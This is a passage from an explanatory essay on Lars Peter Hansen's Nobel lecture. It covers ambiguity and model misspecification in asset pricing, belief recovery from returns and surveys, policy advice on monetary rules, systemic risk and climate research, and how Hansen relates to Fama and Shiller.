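To find the error rate for a given θ, Hansen and Sargent simulate many histories from each model, count how often the likelihood ratio favours the wrong one, and average the two frequencies. The economist still has to decide which error rate is acceptable. In the growth example, an error rate of 20 per cent after 50 years allows a shift of only 0.24 points, and the volatility ratio reaches 0.29 instead of 0.4. The error rate makes the size of the doubt easier to judge, but when there are several kinds of doubt, the economist still has some freedom in how to combine them. Hansen and Sargent set one penalty for the dynamics within each model and another for hidden states and the choice of model, with an overall error rate of 20 per cent. When they switched off the first kind of doubt and strengthened the second to keep the same rate, the aversion to good news largely disappeared.

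**Better-informed traders might drive out distorted beliefs**, because people who bet on the wrong probabilities should lose money to those who know the right ones. Hansen cites work by Lawrence Blume, David Easley and others in which distorted beliefs can survive in the long run. He also expects this process to be slow when the statistical evidence is weak.

The growth example gives an idea of how slowly pessimists' consumption falls relative to that of well-informed traders. Suppose both groups have the same patience and a ρ of 5, and can trade claims on every outcome. The ratio of the pessimists' consumption to the others' is then proportional to M_t^{1/5} and typically halves about every 62 years. With logarithmic utility, people bet more heavily on their beliefs, and the ratio halves about every 12 years. Hansen's answer therefore works much better if traders are cautious than if they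 are bold. A large group of informed traders would also weaken the effect of pessimism on prices from the start. But the objection assumes that somebody knows the right model, and in Hansen and Sargent's example nobody could learn it from 61 years of data.

Hansen says that his lecture does not explain how to choose a benchmark. The choice matters because the investor measures departures from the benchmark, and the economist uses it to calculate how much of a risk price reflects doubt. A worst-case growth rate of 1.66 per cent could come from a benchmark of 2 per cent and strong doubt, or from one of 1.8 per cent and mild doubt. Christensen proves more generally that even someone who knew the worst-case model completely could not recover both the benchmark and the investor's preferences from it. Hansen offers less a rule than a preference for simple models with some basis in empirical work,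 and he considers the perfect model unattainable.

### Recovering beliefs from returns and surveys

In the lecture, Hansen sketches a test that doesn't require choosing a particular worst case. The economist fixes S̃, considers every M that would make the pricing equations hold, and finds the smallest. If even that one is large, distorted beliefs are a poor explanation. *Robust identification of investor beliefs* (Chen, Hansen and Hansen, 2020) develops the method and applies it to quarterly US data from 1954 to 2016.

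Chen and colleagues set risk aversion to 1, which makes S̃ one divided by the return on total wealth. They used the return on the stock market as a substitute for the return on total wealth. Investors' beliefs had to account for the returns on Treasury bills and on three standard stock portfolios built by Eugene Fama and Kenneth French. The beliefs had to fit each of these four returns separately when the ratio of dividends to share prices was low, middling or high, which makes twelve conditions. A high ratio has tended to precede high returns. They treated this pattern as real, although economists dispute how reliable it is.

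The smallest distortion that met all the conditions had a relative entropy of 0.0284 a quarter. At that rate, the chance of mistakenly rejecting rational expectations halves about every 24 quarters. Chernoff's measure, which treats the two possible mistakes symmetrically, gives a slower rate of 0.0096 and a half-life of 72 quarters, or 18 years. The half-life in the growth example was 49 years, so the distortion needed to match actual returns is considerably easier to detect. Part of the reason is that the distortion in the growth example had to match only one number, whereas this one had to account for several portfolios in three different states. At Chernoff's rate, the error of a test between the two models would fall to roughly 4 or 5 per cent over the 63 years of the sample.

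The recovered beliefs are pessimistic. In the data, the market spent 42 per cent of the time in the state with a low dividend–price ratio, where expected returns are low, and 27 per cent in the state with a high ratio. Under the least distorted beliefs, the figures are 76 and 4 per cent. Investors would be acting as if poor returns were normal and good spells were rare and short. Chen and colleagues then allowed 20 per cent more entropy than the minimum and calculated the full range of beliefs that fit. Across the range, investors expected a market return below the historical average. They also expected a much smaller reward for holding stocks than investors had historically earned.

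Chen and colleagues call the plausibility of a distortion of this size "a judgment call". It may be too large for investors who are only slightly wrong, which would count against the model with a risk aversion of 1. Or it may be defensible, in which case the calculation has found its most plausible form. A mixed account, in which somewhat higher risk aversion leaves less for beliefs to explain, fits the numbers better, although Chen and colleagues did not estimate one. Their method cannot distinguish doubt from ordinary error, because a cautious investor and a mistaken one can have the same M.

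Survey forecasts could narrow the range. If forecasters expect growth of 2 per cent, the economist can require that expected growth under the recovered probabilities also be 2 per cent. Chen and colleagues explain how to add such a condition but do not use survey data in their application. Survey data often cover fewer years than return data, and surveys rarely record a full set of probabilities.

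Anmol Bhandari, Jaroslav Borovička and Paul Ho started from surveys instead, applying a model of this kind to household forecasts and letting the degree of doubt change over time. American households tend to predict higher unemployment and inflation than statistical forecasts do, especially in recessions. A single worst-case model can account for both errors if households see high unemployment and inflation as parts of the same bad outcome. This is a stricter test than fitting prices, because the same doubt has to explain several forecasts at once.

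It is less clear which probabilities people report when asked for a forecast. An investor who fears misspecification might answer with the benchmark but trade according to the worst case. A survey without pessimism would then be compatible with Hansen's argument, and a pessimistic one could reflect either doubt about the model or ordinary pessimism. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing survey answers with the range of beliefs recovered from returns alone, to check whether people invest according to the forecasts they give.

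## The advice to policymakers and how economists received the lecture

Hansen ends the lecture with brief advice for policymakers, who have the same difficulty as these investors. Policymakers do not fully know how the economy responds to what they do, and each adjustment in a complicated policy helps only if the response is roughly what they predicted. When they do not understand the complexity they are dealing with, Hansen writes, "perhaps it is the simpler policies that are more prudent." He thinks this could apply to monetary policy, environmental policy and the oversight of financial markets.

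Hansen hedged the remark deliberately. When Clement (2015) asked him about it in *Interview with Lars Peter Hansen*, for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, he said that he had no formal proof, that some simple rules are bad, and that he meant simplicity as a possibility to take seriously. He added that uncertainty is not a reason to do nothing, because waiting for better knowledge can make later action very costly or impossible.

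### When simple policies do better

Hansen's model here is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1960 for a simple monetary rule because monetary policy works with "long and variable lags" that nobody understands well. Friedman had already set out the arithmetic in 1953. Let σ_x be the standard deviation of output when the central bank does nothing, σ_y the standard deviation of the swings that policy adds, and r the correlation between the two. The variance of output is then

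σ_x² + σ_y² + 2rσ_xσ_y

Policy steadies the economy only if r, the correlation between the effects of policy and the economy's own swings, is below −σ_y/(2σ_x), where σ_y is the standard deviation of the policy effects and σ_x that of output without them. If the two standard deviations are equal, the correlation has to be below −0.5. If policy is badly timed and the correlation is only −0.3, the variance of output is 40 per cent higher than if the bank had done nothing.

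A bank that knew the correlation was −0.3 could do better still by acting at three-tenths of full strength, but this would reduce the variance by only 9 per cent. With a correlation of −0.9, the best policy removes 81 per cent of the variance, so giving it up for the sake of simplicity would mean much less stability. Hansen's advice therefore makes most sense where officials know little about the timing and size of their policies' effects.

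He thinks financial oversight is such a case. After the 2008 crisis, governments justified many new rules as ways to limit "systemic risk", the danger of a breakdown in the financial system. In *Challenges in Identifying and Measuring Systemic Risk*, Hansen (2014) calls the term a "grab bag". Some people use it for a modern kind of bank run, some for losses that spread through a network of firms, and some for the insolvency of one big institution. A 2012 survey listed 31 ways to measure it, which Hansen finds disconcerting because they rest on different unstated models. Several measure how far bank shares fall together on very bad days. But share prices also plunged on 19 October 1987 and 14 April 2000, and no major recession followed, so such a measure needs a theory of how market losses reach the rest of the economy.

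In his lecture slides, Hansen cites Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and Daniel Tarullo of the Federal Reserve for the view that systemic risk is too poorly understood to guide oversight reliably. He worries that a vague concept gives regulators too much discretion and exposes them to political pressure. He also told Clement that complicated policy can add to uncertainty in the economy.

One simple alternative is to make banks finance more of their assets with shareholders' money. A bank with 15 of equity for every 100 of assets can absorb a loss of 10 wherever it comes from, so the regulator does not have to predict the source. But as Hansen points out, someone still has to choose the number, and that requires a view of how large losses can be. Unlike a more detailed rule, a flat requirement also treats a safe bond like a speculative loan, which gives banks a reason to prefer the loan.

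### Whether doubt calls for caution

A policy can be simple without being cautious, as with a rule that cuts interest rates to zero whenever unemployment rises. The classic argument for caution comes from William Brainard, who showed in 1967 that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy works should usually do less of it.

Suppose inflation is 2 points above target, and each point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points. A central bank sure of this figure raises the rate by 4 points. If the effect is instead equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75 points, a bank that minimises the average squared gap between inflation and its target raises the rate by only 3.2 points, because a larger increase makes the result less certain.

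This caution depends on the decision rule as well as on the doubt. A max-min bank goes back to the full 4 points because a rise of 3.2 could miss the target by 1.2 points if the policy turned out to be weak, while a rise of 4 would miss by 1 point whether the policy was weak or strong.

The best response also depends on what the bank does not know. Suppose the bank is sure that the effect is 0.5 but unsure how long inflation lasts. It changes the rate once, and in each later year a share p of the remaining gap persists. The bank dislikes large moves, so it minimises the sum of the squared gaps plus a quarter of the square of the rate rise. If p is 0.5, it raises the rate by 2.3 points. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, it raises the rate by 3.0 points, and a max-min bank raises it by 3.4. In 2002, Ulf Söderström found that doubt about the persistence of inflation can make the best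 response stronger. Marc Giannoni reached a similar result the same year for a max-min central bank in a model where people look ahead.

Brainard's policymaker holds back because stronger action widens the range of possible results. When the uncertainty is instead about how much damage an untreated problem will do, a stronger response limits the possible damage. Hansen accepts that the design of a robust rule can depend on where the model may be wrong, so his argument for simplicity does not determine how strongly officials should act.

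### Climate policy as a test

In the lecture, Hansen concedes that economists still had to work out how to include ambiguity and misspecification when studying policy interventions. One difficulty is that a new policy changes which outcomes people fear. Investors who tilt probabilities by the exponential formula multiply the relative probability of a crisis by 2.72 if they would lose θ in it, but by only 1.65 if a new insurance scheme halves that loss. An economist who kept their beliefs fixed would miss part of the scheme's effect. Earlier economists made a similar mistake when they kept people's forecasts fixed while the government changed its rules.

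Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2021), in *Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy*, attempted a full policy calculation, although they avoided this difficulty by giving the decisions to a single imaginary planner, who chooses how much carbon the world emits. Combining nine models of carbon in the atmosphere with sixteen models of temperature gives 144 estimates of how much emissions warm the planet, and the benchmark weights them equally. The planner also faces twenty possible curves for the economic damage from severe warming, and learns which curve is right only at a random moment after warming passes 1.5°C.

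Emissions before that moment are about 20 per cent lower when the planner doubts the models than when the planner trusts the benchmark. The social cost of carbon, which is the value today of the damage from emitting a little more, is 20 to 30 per cent higher. The planner cuts emissions early even though better information will arrive later. Once it arrives, emissions rise if the damage curve turns out to be one of the mildest, and stay low under most of the others. The cautious choice is also the stronger climate policy, because emissions expose the planner to unknown damage.

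These figures use the middle of three settings for the penalty on departures from the benchmark. Barnett and colleagues judge the settings by the probabilities they produce, and call the one that allows the most doubt "arguably extreme". If the planner applied the penalty to economic growth in general, the setting that allows the least doubt would correspond to a risk aversion of 21, and the middle one, by the same formula, to about 100. Barnett and colleagues apply the penalty only to climate and damage, where the distortions are smaller, but a reader who finds the middle setting's degree of doubt excessive should expect a smaller cut.

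*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a simpler method, comparing policies across existing models of the climate and economy. The most robust policy ends net carbon emissions by 2050 and holds warming to an average of 2.2°C across the scenarios.

Hansen and his co-authors have since added research into clean technology to their model. In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, a set of slides by Barnett, Brock and colleagues from May 2026, the planner can spend on a large research project that could one day make the economy carbon-neutral. More spending makes an early breakthrough more likely, but its date is uncertain. The table shows the share of output the planner spends on this research, depending on which part of the model is in doubt.

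| Source of doubt | Moderate doubt | Stronger doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Warming caused by emissions | 0.63% | 0.64% |
| Economic damage from warming | 0.67% | 0.71% |
| Productivity | 0.61% | 0.58% |
| Date of the breakthrough | 1.23% | 2.23% |
| All of these | 1.44% | 3.34% |

A planner who doubts the breakthrough fears that success will come late, which makes research less attractive. But success would also end exposure to climate damage, which is worth more to a planner who fears the worst. The second effect outweighs the first until doubt becomes extreme. In a version with doubt about technology alone, research spending rises from 0.75 to 2.88 per cent of output as doubt grows, then falls to 1.55 per cent when the planner sees the breakthrough as almost unattainable. Doubt affects emissions much less than it affects research. The *Review of Financial Studies* has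 conditionally accepted the paper, according to Barnett and colleagues.

This work provides much of the formal policy analysis that Hansen wanted, but it offers less support for his remark about simplicity. A uniform carbon tax is a simple instrument, but to set its level, the planner solves a problem with 144 climate models and twenty damage curves, and the tax changes as the planet warms. Barnett and colleagues also don't compare the planner's policy with a cruder rule to see how much the extra detail helps.

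### Between Fama and Shiller

Much of the early commentary was about where Hansen stood in the disagreement between the other two laureates. Business Insider's *Robert Shiller Blasts Fellow Nobelists' Ideas To Their Face* said Fama and Hansen both "believe markets are efficient", meaning that rational investors take in all known information and price assets accordingly.

That is a poor description of the lecture. Hansen assumed rational expectations in his early tests, but he writes that the puzzles they exposed led him to explore specific alternatives. He does not declare markets inefficient either. An investor who fears misspecification may use all the available information and still demand a high return, because the information does not show which model is right. As Fama emphasised, any test of efficiency also tests some model of how investors value risk, so rejecting one such model does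 not settle whether markets are efficient.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Our Hansen Moment* (2013) comes closer. It places Hansen between Fama and Shiller, and notes that he used ideas from Fama's theory without fully accepting market efficiency. It praises GMM and borrowing from rival schools, but does not discuss ambiguity. Its hope that Hansen's approach might help prevent or predict the next financial crisis is bolder than anything he claims about systemic risk.

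Cochrane, who attended the lectures and wrote about them on his blog in December 2013, was at first also tempted to place Hansen between Fama and Shiller. Fama assumes investors have the right probabilities, while Shiller thinks fads distort them. The belief distortion M seemed to Cochrane a disciplined way to put Shiller's distortions into a model that data could reject. But when Cochrane suggested that Hansen present the talk this way, Hansen replied that he wished the debate between rational and behavioural finance would just go away.

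Cochrane came to think that Hansen was at the opposite end from Shiller. He thought Shiller wanted finance to learn from psychology and interpret events in prose, while Hansen wanted it to resemble physics. For Hansen, as Cochrane reads him, economists should write down a model and test it, and a failed test counts against that model, not against "rational" or "behavioural" explanations in general. Both descriptions of Hansen are reasonable. He shares Shiller's interest in beliefs that depart from rational expectations, but his method is further from Shiller's than Fama's is.

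Campbell traces both Hansen's and Shiller's work on beliefs to the idea that investors do not know the true model of the economy, but he sees two differences. First, investors in much of behavioural finance make mistakes that harm them, whereas pessimism in Hansen's models can be a sensible defence against a wrong model. Campbell therefore thinks ambiguity aversion blurs the line between rational and irrational behaviour. Second, Hansen's investors err only on the side of fear, while Shiller also writes about greed.

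This second difference limits what Hansen can explain. According to Cochrane, Fama had offered to believe in bubbles if Shiller could find a way to reliably predict negative market returns. Fear of a bad model raises the return that investors demand for holding shares, so it cannot by itself make returns predictably negative. Hansen sketches a way to include overconfidence but does not develop it in the lecture. Some investors in a model could trust the benchmark completely while others doubt it. If the benchmark is wrong, the investors who trust it are overconfident.

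A more radical objection to all three laureates is that they gave different answers to a rather narrow question, whether individual investors are rational, and that none of them showed how a sophisticated financial economy could produce the patterns they found. Another part of the objection is that markets don't reveal information about the future, because today's prices are themselves temporary. Hansen would accept part of the objection, since he told Clement that a model for policy has to fill in many of the details that GMM leaves out. The point about prices is a weaker objection to the lecture, because on Hansen's own account prices are hard to read as forecasts.

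### What later work uses

The lecture's influence is hard to separate from that of the research it summarises. Much of the material had appeared in earlier papers, and economists who use it often cite those papers. In March 2026 the bibliographic database EconPapers listed 78 citations of the lecture's working-paper version.

GMM is the clearest case. *Econometrica* rejected the first version of the paper, which Hansen submitted in 1979, but Clement later called the method the "gold standard" in the interview. According to Campbell, Hansen's papers with Richard (1987) and Jagannathan (1991) started lines of research that were still active in 2014. Work on robust decisions mostly draws on Hansen's books and articles with Thomas Sargent. For example, *An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025) cites those works and the climate papers for robust control when it introduces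 a planner who fears that the climate model is wrong.

The lecture's more distinctive contribution is its vocabulary, which distinguishes risk, ambiguity and misspecification and applies all three to both the economist and the people in the model. Aydogan and colleagues make the same distinction in their card experiments, as do Hansen, Marinacci and their co-authors in later theoretical work. In their 2021 climate paper, Barnett and colleagues explain that they put uncertainty "inside" the planner's problem because policymakers face it just as outside researchers do.
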